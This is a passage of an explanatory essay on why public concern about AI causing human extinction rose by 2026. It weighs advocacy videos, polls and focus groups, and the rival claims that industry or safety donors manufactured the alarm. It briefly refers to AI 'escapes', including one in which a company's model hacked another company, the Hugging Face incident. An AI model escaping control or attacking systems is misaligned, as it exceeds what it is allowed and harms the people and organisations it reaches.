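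Events also need publicity to reach a wide audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The organisation and the news were the same in both cases, but paying the creator gave ControlAI access to people who would never have looked for its channel.

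Even so, the known audiences are small next to the change in national awareness. Add together ControlAI's two sponsored videos, Spartz's hit and the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Ladish appears:

1.6 + 1.8 + 10 + 5.8 = 19.2 million views

Suppose that every view came from a different American adult, and that 40 percent of them put AI on their list of likely causes and kept it there:

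19.2 million × 0.4 = 7.7 million people, or 3 percent of adults

Unprompted awareness rose by 19 points between April 2024 and the summer of 2026. Under these very generous assumptions, the four videos would explain about a sixth of the rise. The true share is surely lower, because many viewers live abroad, watched more than one of the videos, or already agreed. Advocates' total contribution could be larger, since there were other videos and MIRI says that millions of people saw interviews with the book's authors. But it is still hard to explain most of the rise without counting the ordinary news coverage that the events produced.

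The book may have had more effect in Congress. MIRI says that several members told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Sherman consulted Soares on a bill. MIRI was raising money when it reported those conversations, but the bill is public. A change in the views of a few members of Congress would not show up in a poll, but those members may matter more to the outcome than several million viewers.

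The August focus groups are the closest to a direct test of how events and advocates work together. In those groups, the Hugging Face incident and an explanation of the risk together persuaded people whom neither had persuaded alone. Some of the renewed concern therefore depended on both and can't be attributed to events or advocates alone.

That defence is limited because journalists routinely explain incidents after they happen. Advocates can claim credit for their 2024 work only if it made those explanations quicker, clearer or more widely heard than they would otherwise have been, and nobody has shown that it did so for the public.

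### Was the alarm manufactured?

Ball's explanation for the revival is harsher. He thinks the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction, and that reporters let it because they assume the people who make a technology understand it best. Decades of stories about intelligent machines had prepared the public, and companies exploited those stories to present their founders as geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for ordinary people to judge. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter only expressed shock. Ball wanted her to ask what the number was based on.

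The complaint about journalism is fair, because a probability of extinction is one person's judgement and a reporter should ask where it came from. The claim about the industry is only partly right. Mythos supports it, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how good the model is. The escapes are harder to explain this way, because a company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to gain from admitting that its product hacked another company. Coxon also denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had given up his job to make it.

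The focus groups are a rough test of Ball's theory that people fear AI because its makers told them to. If that were true, the makers' warnings should have persuaded people. In July those warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives, and liberals were also the group whose concern rose between 2023 and September 2026, according to YouGov. Ball may therefore be right about part of the public.

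Many of the industry's allies make the opposite charge, that wealthy outsiders manufactured the fear to hurt AI companies or win rules that favour some of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would help Anthropic. This charge also has some basis. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Safety groups do pay for videos, and viewers are entitled to know who paid for them.

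Kokotajlo replied that advocates are not raising the alarm to help the laboratories, but he conceded that many in the movement are too close to the companies and too slow to propose measures that would hurt them. If spending alone could create public opinion on AI, the industry should have been winning. The pro-industry network Leading the Future had more than $100 million behind it by August 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's video programme, at $100,000 a month, would cost $1.2 million a year.

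The best evidence on who is behind the opposing campaign comes from Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the safety groups' funding, a "doomer cult", and tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had appeared before Coxon resigned, and each spiked immediately afterward.

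Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (which funds some of the political advocacy), other anti-regulation groups and the White House. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think that talk of danger is hype. He concluded that the charge of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as the accused.

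That is probably true, but the spike is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. Posts from safety advocates must have spiked in the same week, because everyone was arguing about the same news. Johnston also began with accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all sceptics had links to the industry. The financial ties are better evidence than the timing, but they establish only that the opposition has paid participants, not that its followers are insincere. The same is true of the safety movement.

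Johnston thinks the campaign is working. A Pentagon account said that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", the White House shared the post, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, worries that money on both sides has led politicians to embrace or resist AI safety according to party. But the partisan divide predates the campaign that followed Coxon's resignation. In early 2026, months before most Americans had heard of Hugging Face or Coxon, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology might end the human race.
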